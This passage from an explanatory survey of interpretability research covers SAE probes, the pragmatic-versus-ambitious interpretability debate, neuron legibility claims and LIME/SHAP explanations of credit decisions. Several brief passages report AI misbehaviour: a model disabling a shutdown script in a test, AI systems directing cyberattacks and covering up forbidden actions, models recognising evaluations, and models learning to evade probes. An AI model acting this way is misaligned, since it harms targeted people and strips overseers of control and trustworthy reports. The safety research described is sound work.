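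The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. The researchers disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They also placed some harmful text in innocuous tasks, such as counting its words. The final test used 3,850 examples from other collections, with new jailbreaks and new innocuous tasks, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

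The score was the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and just over 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Classifiers that combined about 20 features fit it and were almost perfect on held-out examples of the same kind, but they were clearly worse on the unfamiliar data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

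To test whether the SAEs lost information, the researchers also trained linear probes on the reconstructions. The table shows how much lower these probes scored than probes trained on the real activations.

| SAE | Training data | Held-out data of the same kind | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The information lost in the reconstruction barely affected results on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, it raised the share of misranked message pairs from about one in a thousand to about one in twenty. A developer who tested only on familiar data would have concluded that the reconstruction preserved everything important.

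Smith and colleagues could not tell why the SAEs did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have done poorly. The dictionary may have lacked some of the relevant concepts or learned them badly. Or it may have represented accidental patterns as clearly as meaningful ones, so that using few features gave no protection against relying on the accidental ones.

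SAEs did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the data. Among the features that best separated harmful from harmless messages, the researchers found one for question marks, and realised that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed such differences before running the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. They think they might have found the problem without SAEs, but they are not sure.

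The team decided to make SAE research a lower priority because parallel projects had also found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at other kinds of probing, at steering and at removing knowledge from models. It stressed that one negative result would not have justified the decision, since the task might have suited SAEs badly. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025) reports that SAE probes did not consistently beat simpler ones even under difficult conditions, and warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to practical usefulness. However, an Anthropic study of biology-related misuse found a slight advantage for SAEs, and another study found them better at detecting personal information, except when the text was only in English.

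These comparisons test SAEs as classifiers for properties that researchers had already chosen. SAEs can also reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, which a linear probe cannot do because it needs labelled examples. Researchers still use them for this purpose. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) described SAEs as a valuable tool and introduced a new variant.

### The pragmatic argument

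In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. It would instead work on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress on "proxy tasks", objective tests on current models that stand in for a larger goal. The team recommended starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing complicated ones only when those fail.

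The team wanted such tests because of its own experience with SAE research. It spent much of 2024 designing SAEs with lower reconstruction error, but nobody could say how low the error had to be or what a given improvement would make possible. The team thinks it learned much more from tasks such as detecting harmful requests, where a method could clearly fail.

One of its main examples comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognised that it was being tested. Researchers countered this by steering the model with a pattern derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, which worked at least as well as SAE features. They needed only a very incomplete understanding of the model to do this.

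Another example needed no access to the model's internals. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it would be shut down before it finished solving a set of mathematics problems. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they changed the prompt to state that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

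Google DeepMind also gave reasons to think that complete explanation is still far off. Features may be spread over several layers. Modern models write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, which makes the whole computation much more complicated than one pass through the network. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts can compensate, which hides what the disabled part did. The error of SAEs and similar methods also "shows no signs of going away".

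The team thinks networks contain some readable structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. This resembles the model in the discussion of Suzuki and Wang's theorem, which follows one simple rule with many memorised exceptions. If so, researchers can explain much of a model's behaviour briefly, but each further step towards completeness will take more effort and give less readable results. The team does not claim to have proved this, and says it can't rule out that more ambitious goals would succeed with time and investment. Nanda was already pessimistic by then. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, he thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

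### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao replied within days with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), arguing that full understanding is still worth pursuing. Gao works at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion.

Gao compares testing a model from outside with debugging software by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a small and possibly misleading clue. A debugger, which shows the program's whole internal state, can reveal at once that several assumptions were wrong. Seeing the internal state matters most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as when a model pursuing hidden aims acts just like an honest one.

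Gao's other main argument is that future models will probably differ from today's, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. If researchers know why it works, they have a better chance of predicting when it will fail.

DeepMind's team thought that research without practical tests tends to drift. Gao answers that ambitious research has good tests too. In one, researchers write an explanation of when each feature is active, replace the real activations with ones simulated from the explanation, and check whether the model still performs well. Every current method scores zero on the strictest versions, so researchers use weaker ones and try to work towards the stricter ones. Supporters of the pragmatic approach could take the zero as a sign that the goal is far away, but Gao thinks it gives the field a clear measure with plenty of room for improvement.

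Gao cites work on circuits as evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. Those heads have 64 channels each, or over 1,500 in total, and the explanation left out the layers of neurons. More recent work at OpenAI explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because OpenAI trained new models with very few connections to make them easier to read. Gao hopes this approach could lead to a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, a small language model from 2018, and that its lessons would help with larger models.

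One commenter questioned whether the goal makes sense. If full understanding means that a person could answer any question about a model, it is impossible, because the model contains more detail than a person can hold. Unlimited time for each question wouldn't help, since hidden structure anywhere in the model could make an answer wrong. If the aim is only to answer more reliably than current methods do, the commenter saw little reason to call it ambitious. This objection is close to Suzuki and Wang's theorem, and it applies to a complete and legible explanation of a whole model, which Gao's debugger doesn't require. Programmers rarely understand all of a large program, but they can inspect any part of it, and knowing that the debugger shows the program's true state is useful in itself.

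Another commenter warned that if developers train a model until a partial method, such as a probe, no longer detects bad behaviour, the model may learn to continue the behaviour in a form the probe misses. The commenter argued that a deeper explanation might be harder to evade, and would also let developers correct the cause of the behaviour.

### Whether simple baselines select against understanding

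*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 essay, objects to how the pragmatic approach measures success. The approach compares looking inside a model, which takes a lot of resources, with methods that take fewer, such as prompting. Research then survives if it beats those methods on the chosen task, even if other research produced more understanding. The essay argues that a field cannot keep separate scores for understanding a model and for changing its behaviour, because the second score will come to dominate.

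The essay's example is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed at Anthropic (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. The descriptions are much easier to read than a list of SAE features, and Anthropic has used them in safety audits. According to the essay, nobody can trace a description back to the part of the activation that produced it, and the describing model could describe thoughts the original model never had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not explicitly reward readable or faithful descriptions, but they found that the descriptions became more informative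 as training went on, and they checked important findings with other methods.

The essay's objection has some merit. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to aim for signs of success within about two weeks, and it holds studies of toy models to a higher standard because their results may not carry over to advanced systems. Nanda's own study of modular addition, which produced one of the field's most complete explanations, would have had trouble meeting that standard.

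DeepMind's team also accepts any surprising, correct prediction derived from an explanation as a proxy task, even if it involves no comparison with prompting. For example, if a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations, then removing that direction should make it comply with harmful requests, and it does. Tests like this measure understanding directly. The selection effect is strongest when the aim is to offer a better tool, because the team considers comparison with simple baselines essential in that case.

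The remaining disagreement is mostly about how to divide researchers' time. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. They expect too many researchers to choose basic science anyway, because they enjoy it. One critic replied that such planning drives people away from important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. That is true of some great discoveries, but it does not help anyone decide which of today's unproven research programmes deserves ten more years.

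### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had been the most prominent group working towards full understanding. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had mainly focused on a long-term programme "aimed at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey wrote that over the previous year the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" towards research that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

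Lindsey's main reason is that safety work now needs interpretability. Developers have mostly looked for problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, and the team worries that this will work less well as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading activations directly might reveal what is missing from the text.

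The team also has real incidents to investigate. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To find the cause, investigators often need to know what the model was representing when it acted, or which details of the situation influenced it. A partial explanation can answer these questions because they are narrow and concern particular events.

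These reasons concern urgency and don't imply that full understanding is impossible, but they change what the team needs from an explanation. An investigator can work with an incomplete dictionary if other evidence confirms what they find with it, but a monitor that must catch every dangerous act can fail because a single feature is missing. The team is also continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise from their training, and plans to describe models at several levels of detail instead of always starting from the smallest components.

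## Reading single neurons: the 2026 dispute over how legible networks already are

Researchers turned to SAEs because they believed single neurons were too tangled to read. Nick Cammarata helped establish that belief while at OpenAI, but in October 2026 he argued that it was mistaken. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes that a network's own neurons are its readable building blocks, so researchers can study them directly instead of training a second network to untangle them. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis.

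The essay attracted a lot of attention. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, mentions one reader who called it the most important AI paper of the year. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire.

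### Rereading an image network

Much of the early evidence for tangled neurons came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in which Cammarata and others had found almost no readable neurons in the last layer. Cammarata now blames flaws in the architecture that overloaded the later layers, and weak tools that made those layers look even less readable. Designers have since found ways to help deep layers learn. He reports that when these ordinary fixes are applied, without changing the network's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret.

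He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, which gives a better test of superposition. If networks put unrelated features in the same neuron when they run short of neurons, the small versions should be the hardest to interpret. Cammarata found them broadly legible too, but with coarser concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. However, these networks sort pictures into categories that people chose, which makes them more likely to have neurons that people can name.

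The well-known cat and car neuron came from the same network. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape shared by cats and cars. If so, the neuron would detect a single feature, though a V shape doesn't obviously explain the cat legs that AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* also lists among its triggers.

Cammarata has also withdrawn his reading of the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and concluded that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit that shows such storage and recovery. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can happen, so the dispute is about how much of it there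 is in the networks people use.

### How one neuron comes to have several triggers

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is a reasonable extension of the one before, though someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its triggers unrelated.

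This idea needs a limit, because a patient reader can find a chain of small steps between almost any two things. Cammarata's best evidence is that he watched neurons grow over training, so he didn't have to invent the chains afterwards. A stricter test would predict a neuron's next offshoot before it appears.

### Poles and thresholds

Cammarata's figures for language models count poles instead of whole neurons. In many recent language models, a neuron calculates two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u, and combines them:

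activation = s(g) × u, where s(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

The first sum acts as a gate. If g is 3, s(g) is 2.86, so a u of 2 gives an activation of 5.7 and a u of −2 gives −5.7. If g is −3, s(g) is only −0.14, and the same values of u give activations of about 0.3 in size. An open gate allows strong activations of either sign. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. Positive and negative activations, the neuron's two poles, push this total in opposite directions, and each can have a different function.

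In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The model has 25,600 neurons in each of its 64 layers, which makes about 3.3 million poles, two per neuron. If the audits are representative, between 66,000 and 131,000 poles remain unexplained.

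All these percentages depend on how weak an activation has to be before the audit ignores it. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says the weak activations mostly add related jobs, but including them lowers the share of poles with a single job.

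The type of threshold also matters. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one word in 100,000. An auditor who keeps everything above half the neuron's maximum sees only those words. An auditor who keeps the top 1% of activations sees 1,000 words for each strong one, nearly all of them weak, and could find no clear pattern where the first auditor found a neuron for the Titanic. Cammarata opposes using one threshold for all neurons and advises against treating the overall score as precise. He included the score because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

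### What changed after 2023

Three years earlier, very few neurons had seemed interpretable. Cammarata had started a project at OpenAI in which a language model described neurons in an older model and researchers tested how well each description predicted the neuron's activations. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

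Some of the change comes from better tools. Researchers can now have AI agents run many experiments on a neuron, follow it through training, and examine its effects as well as what activates it. Looking only at what activates a neuron still causes mistakes. Cammarata's own audit tool wrongly attributed some "unrelated jobs" to the Titanic neuron because it checked only the preceding text, while the neuron was often helping to predict that the word "boat" would come next.

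The models are also newer, and the tests differ. The OpenAI project tested whether a description could predict a neuron's activations, while the audit of Qwen3-32B tested whether a pole's triggers belong together. A neuron can easily pass the second test and fail the first. Counting poles separately also raises the percentage, since a neuron with two unrelated poles counts as two coherent units. So the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure progress on a single scale. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) still call polysemanticity "widespread" and a fundamental challenge for reading neurons in language models.

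### Goodfire's test of written descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) puts the essay's claims to a harder test. The study comes from Goodfire and Cammarata is a co-author, so it is not an independent check. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some groups of its neurons for each word.

They first removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups each time the model ran, which raised its loss by 2.9%. The model therefore seems to depend mostly on a small minority of strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe. But as with SAE reconstructions, a small rise in loss can be equivalent to a large cut in training, so the weak activations may matter more than they seem to.

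Next, they traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that was far more important than the rest. The others had a few modes, which the researchers could usually interpret. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used the description to predict when the neuron would fire. The model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text seldom resembles the passages that activate a particular neuron, such as passages about Colorado. If a neuron rarely fires, most of the passages flagged at this accuracy would also be false positives. For example, if a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000 and the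 model is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't, then among 100,000 passages the model would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995.

The simulation test is more convincing. The researchers switched off a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, then substituted activations that a model had simulated from the neuron's description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could have repaired. A description that merely sounded plausible would not have done that. But the test measured the effect of removing each neuron individually. It doesn't show how the model would perform with simulated activations everywhere, which is closer to Leo Gao's stricter test.

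### From naming parts to explaining behaviour

A neuron's label usually describes what makes it fire, which may not reveal what it does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in a Llama model that raises the probability of the name "John" for questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic judging by its triggers, but its output is the same in both cases. The automatic description of its triggers didn't mention John.

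Shone and Dunlap did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, so it gives Cammarata some support from outside Goodfire. They judged each neuron by what it adds to the output, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. They also found that changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, most of which represented something related to that fact. Someone could label each of those neurons correctly and still not know how the model combines them, or what it would answer if half of them were missing.

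Circuits go a step further because they describe connections. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that circuits traced through neurons performed as well as circuits built from SAE features, with no more parts. This removes one reason for preferring SAEs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also weakens the case for learned features. It found that many features of transcoders, relatives of SAEs that learn to imitate a layer of neurons, were essentially single neurons. The remaining features varied with the random start of training, but they included many readable concepts that no single neuron matched, so reading only neurons would miss those concepts.

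Readable neurons also do not rule out superposition elsewhere. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two, and the dimensions of Qwen3-32B illustrate the difference. Its 1.6 million neurons all write to a residual stream of 5,120 numbers. At most 5,120 directions in that space can be at right angles to each other, so the neurons' outputs must overlap, even if each neuron has a clear function. Later neurons have to extract the relevant signals from the mixture.

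Neuron names can be useful without a full explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text without labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than trained classifiers. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

### The critics

The sharpest published criticism came from Jacob Hilton of ARC, the group that could not explain a 432-parameter network. *Media Monitor* reports that Hilton put researchers' understanding of the best models' inner workings at less than 0.01%, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. This figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because Cammarata counts poles with a recognisable function, while ARC wants explanations that let one deduce how well a network performs.

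According to the same summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Goodfire's measurements, published three weeks later, partly address the first criticism. They do less to address the second, because researchers still have to work out how the neurons act together.

Neel Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update to the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) adds that he thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far. His team at Google DeepMind had already given up on complete reverse-engineering, and only some of its reasons concerned the units of analysis. Clean neurons would not address the other reasons, such as the long chains of reasoning that modern models write.

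Cammarata concedes part of this. He told MIT Technology Review that some readers had taken his claims too far, that the findings were not a full solution, and that it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

### What 97% per neuron would mean for the whole

Together, Cammarata's first two groups make up 97% of poles, which have either one job or two related ones. This doesn't mean that each neuron can be described with 97% accuracy, but suppose someone could do that too. How well could they predict the model's output from the descriptions alone?

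In the worst case, an output depends on n neurons, the errors in their descriptions are independent, and a single error makes the prediction wrong. The chance of a correct prediction is then 0.97ⁿ, which is 74% for 10 neurons, 5% for 100, and about 6 in 100 trillion for 1,000. Shone and Dunlap's work on facts indicates that real networks are less fragile.

Suppose instead that the neurons' effects simply add up. Each of 1,000 neurons pushes the model towards one of two words, with a typical strength of 1, and its description accounts for 97% of the variance in its push. If the pushes are independent and follow a bell curve, their total is typically about √1,000, or 32. The unexplained part of each push is typically about √0.03, or 0.17, and if these errors are also independent, they add up to about 5.5. Someone who summed the described pushes would predict the wrong word about once in 18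 tries. With a million neurons, the total and the error would both grow by the same factor, so the error rate would stay the same.

But neurons in one layer respond to the combined output of earlier layers, so errors can carry forward. Suppose the description of each layer preserves 97% of the explained variance that reaches it, and nothing later corrects the loss. After the 64 layers of Qwen3-32B, 0.97⁶⁴ of the variance is left, or about 14%. The same prediction would then be wrong 38% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The real error rate could be lower, because later layers may correct some errors, or higher, because a small error can open or close a gate.

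These errors build up only when someone predicts the output without running the model. An investigator studying an incident afterwards can read the real activations at every layer, so errors in describing one layer don't carry over to the next. Descriptions that are 97% accurate could therefore be very useful for finding out why a model did something, even if they are nearly useless for ruling out what it might do next.

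### Labels on unfamiliar inputs

The calculation also assumes that the descriptions are equally accurate for every input. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a forum user called testingthewaters objects that Goodfire's results depend on the texts its researchers used. People want interpretability largely to predict how a model will behave in new situations, where a label fitted to ordinary text may fail. Shone and Dunlap cite a 2021 study in which the explanations of neurons changed with the dataset.

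A rare trigger is easy to miss even in familiar text. Goodfire's researchers found a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare "Tornado" mode. If such a mode accounted for one in 1,000 of a neuron's strong activations, a random sample of 100 would miss it about 90% of the time. An attacker who knew of the mode could trigger it deliberately.

testingthewaters suggests trying the descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, the odd strings that make models malfunction, the system prompts that developers write, and random puzzles whose rules a model must learn from the prompt. The essay also proposes a simple standard, which is that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

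Tigges and colleagues did go beyond existing text in one respect, by having a model use the descriptions to write new passages. These activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens, so the descriptions had captured something general about what activates each neuron. However, the model was looking for stronger examples of triggers that the descriptions already named, so this method is unlikely to find triggers that they leave out.

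## Credit scoring: approximate explanations of single decisions

Someone whose loan application a model has rejected needs the reasons for that one decision, and perhaps what would have changed it, whereas descriptions of neurons are meant for researchers who study a whole model. LIME and SHAP are the two best-known ways to produce such reasons. Both are post hoc feature attribution methods, which give each input (or "feature"), such as income, a number for its part in a decision. Both can do this by running the model, without looking inside it.

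Suppose a lender's model scores applicants on two inputs, monthly income and missed payments, and the lender approves anyone with 50 points or more. The model starts at 30 points and adds 10 for each €1,000 of income. It subtracts 10 for each missed payment, or 20 if the applicant earns less than €3,000. An applicant who earns €2,000 and has missed one payment gets 30 + 20 − 20 = 30 points, so the lender refuses. Real models have many more inputs and no rule this simple, but here we can check each explanation against the actual rule.

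### LIME: a simple model fitted near the applicant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). The software invents many applicants similar to the real one, runs the opaque model f on each of them, and fits a simple model g to the results. The simple model is usually a weighted sum, chosen to minimise

Σ w(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for complexity

where z runs over the invented applicants and the weight w(z) is larger for those who are more like the real one.

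For the refused applicant, we could try incomes of €1,500, €2,000 and €2,500, each with zero, one and two missed payments. All nine invented applicants earn less than €3,000, and in that range a weighted sum matches the model's scores exactly. It adds 10 points for each €1,000 of income and subtracts 20 for each missed payment. The applicant is 20 points short and would be approved with an income of €3,000, because at that income the missed payment subtracts only 10 points. Anyone who applied the weighted sum to higher incomes would wrongly conclude that approval takes an income of €4,000.

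A wider neighbourhood gives different numbers. With incomes of €1,000, €2,000 and €3,000, and all nine invented applicants counted equally, the best fit adds 15 points for each €1,000 and subtracts 16.7 for each missed payment. It puts the required income at about €3,100, which is much closer to the true figure, but it gives the applicant a score of 33.3 when the true score is 30. The user has to choose the size of the neighbourhood, and no size is right for every purpose. The software also picks its invented applicants at random, so two runs can give slightly different explanations.

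### SHAP: dividing the score among the inputs

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), compares the applicant with a baseline and divides the difference in score among the inputs. It uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share out the winnings of a team. The software starts from the baseline and switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change in score when its turn comes. Since the credit can depend on the order, the Shapley value is the average over all orders:

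φⱼ = average of [v(S and j) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of inputs switched before input j, and v is the score at that stage.

The baseline is someone who earns €4,000, has never missed a payment and has a score of 70. Changing the income to the applicant's lowers the score to 50, and then adding the missed payment lowers it to 30, so each input gets −20. In the other order, the missed payment lowers the score to 60 and the income then lowers it to 30, so the missed payment gets −10 and income gets −30. The averages are −25 for income and −15 for the missed payment, which add up to −40, the full difference between the applicant's score and the baseline.

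With 30 inputs, there are more than a billion combinations of switched and unswitched inputs, so software usually estimates the averages or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

The baseline matters even more than the neighbourhood does in LIME:

| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| €4,000, no missed payments | 70 | −25 | −15 |
| €2,000, no missed payments | 50 | 0 | −20 |
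| €1,000, two missed payments | 0 | +10 | +20 |
| Equal mix of the first and third | 35 | −7.5 | +2.5 |

Every row divides the score correctly for its own baseline. Income has no effect in the second row because the baseline has the same income. In the third, both inputs count in the applicant's favour because the baseline is someone worse off. The last row is closest to normal practice, which is to average over a sample of past customers. It gives the missed payment a positive value, even though the applicant would have scored 20 points more, and got the loan, without it. An applicant who received only this row would reasonably conclude that the missed payment had done no harm.

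### Inputs that move together

Correlated inputs require another choice. Suppose a second model gives 10 points for each €1,000 of monthly income. It also takes the customer's credit limit as an input, but the limit doesn't affect the score. Every past customer's limit equals their monthly income, which is €2,000 for half of them and €4,000 for the other half, so the average score is 30. A customer with €2,000 scores 20, which leaves a difference of −10 points to divide between income and credit limit.

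One version of SHAP replaces each input independently of the others. Changing the credit limit never changes the score, so this version assigns −10 to income and 0 to the limit. This describes the model correctly, but the software has to run the model on an income of €4,000 with a limit of €2,000, a combination that does not occur in the data. A complicated model could produce strange scores for such combinations, and these would affect the explanation of an ordinary customer's score.

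The other version uses only realistic combinations. Once we know the limit is €2,000, we also know the income, so the expected score drops to 20 whichever input comes first. Each input then gets −5, although the model never uses the limit. The −5 therefore describes what an input reveals about the score, not how the model calculates it. This could be useful in a search for discrimination, because a protected characteristic such as sex gets weight if the model infers it from other inputs.

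An explanation can also describe a model correctly but mislead people about the world. Suppose bonuses have nothing to do with repayment, but reported income includes them, so a model subtracts the bonus to find the regular salary. The bonus then affects the score, and both methods give it a value. An applicant might wrongly infer that people with bonuses are bad at repaying loans. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists many methods that give weight to suppressors, including LIME and several versions of SHAP.

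### What Bilodeau and colleagues proved

Applicants often want to know whether a change in one input would raise their score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that methods that are both complete and linear cannot reliably answer this. A method is complete if the values it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average baseline score. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the value it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from the baseline.

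The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with one input, where completeness requires the value to be the applicant's score minus the baseline score. Two models could both give 30 points at an income of €2,000 and 70 points at the baseline income of €4,000. In the first, the score rises steadily between those incomes. In the second, it falls until €2,500 and then climbs steeply. Income gets −40 in both cases, so nobody could tell from that number whether a small raise would help or hurt the applicant.

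Bilodeau and colleagues extended this to models with many inputs. They chose any two behaviours near the applicant, such as rising and falling, and showed that some pair of models has these behaviours and yet gets the same attribution. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide which behaviour a model has. Let p be the probability of a correct answer for the worst-case model of the first kind, and q the same for the second kind. Then

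p + q ≤ 1

A coin toss already achieves p + q = 1.

The theorem requires part of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood that the question is about, which is nearly always true. The class of possible models must also be flexible enough that predictions can change elsewhere without changing near the applicant. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. The theorem does not apply if the user knows that the model is linear.

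Because p and q describe the worst case, the theorem alone doesn't show that SHAP is useless for the models lenders train. Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing at finding which direction of change would raise the output and at detecting whether the model was sensitive to an input. LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, and other methods that use only nearby inputs could do better on simple tables of data. On images, all the methods were close to guessing.

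People have also relied on this kind of inference outside finance. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. But large effects that cancel each other out can also produce a value near zero.

Narrower questions have reliable answers. The gradient, which is the slope of the model's output at a given point, shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in one input. For larger changes, one can run the model again with the new value. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this direct approach, and found that it could beat many complicated methods once the question was stated precisely. For the refused applicant, two more runs show that either an income of €3,000 or a clean payment record would have led to approval. More runs are needed when several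 inputs can change at once, since five inputs with ten possible values each have 100,000 combinations, but a computer can run most scoring models that many times quickly.

### When explanations of the same decision disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). All of them used attribution methods at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods produce conflicting explanations. One described a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

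Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' complaints into measures of disagreement. The simplest is the share of the most important inputs that two explanations have in common. If one explanation's top three are income, debt and missed payments, and the other's are income, debt and age of account, the agreement is two thirds. Other measures compare the order of the top inputs or their signs. They applied these measures to six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed, across several types of model.

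Practitioners had no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. In a second study, 24 data scientists saw pairs of them and had to say which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Some of these conflicts are only apparent. LIME correctly gives income a positive number for the refused applicant, because more income would raise the score. With the first baseline, SHAP gives it a negative number, which is also correct, because the applicant earns less than the baseline. Nearly all the interviewees knew that they couldn't compare the sizes of the two methods' numbers, but most did compare the signs, which can be just as misleading. The bankruptcy conflict might have had a similar cause, or one of the explanations might have been wrong, and the applicant would have no way to tell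 which.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, which would let developers control the amount of disagreement. This would spare users some confusion, and a model that is simpler near each applicant might be easier to explain. But two methods can agree and both be misleading, so agreement is weak evidence that either is faithful to the model.

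When explanations of a decision differ, a lender can also choose the most flattering one. Researchers have shown that people can manipulate methods such as LIME and SHAP to hide what a model does.

### Rudin's case for readable models

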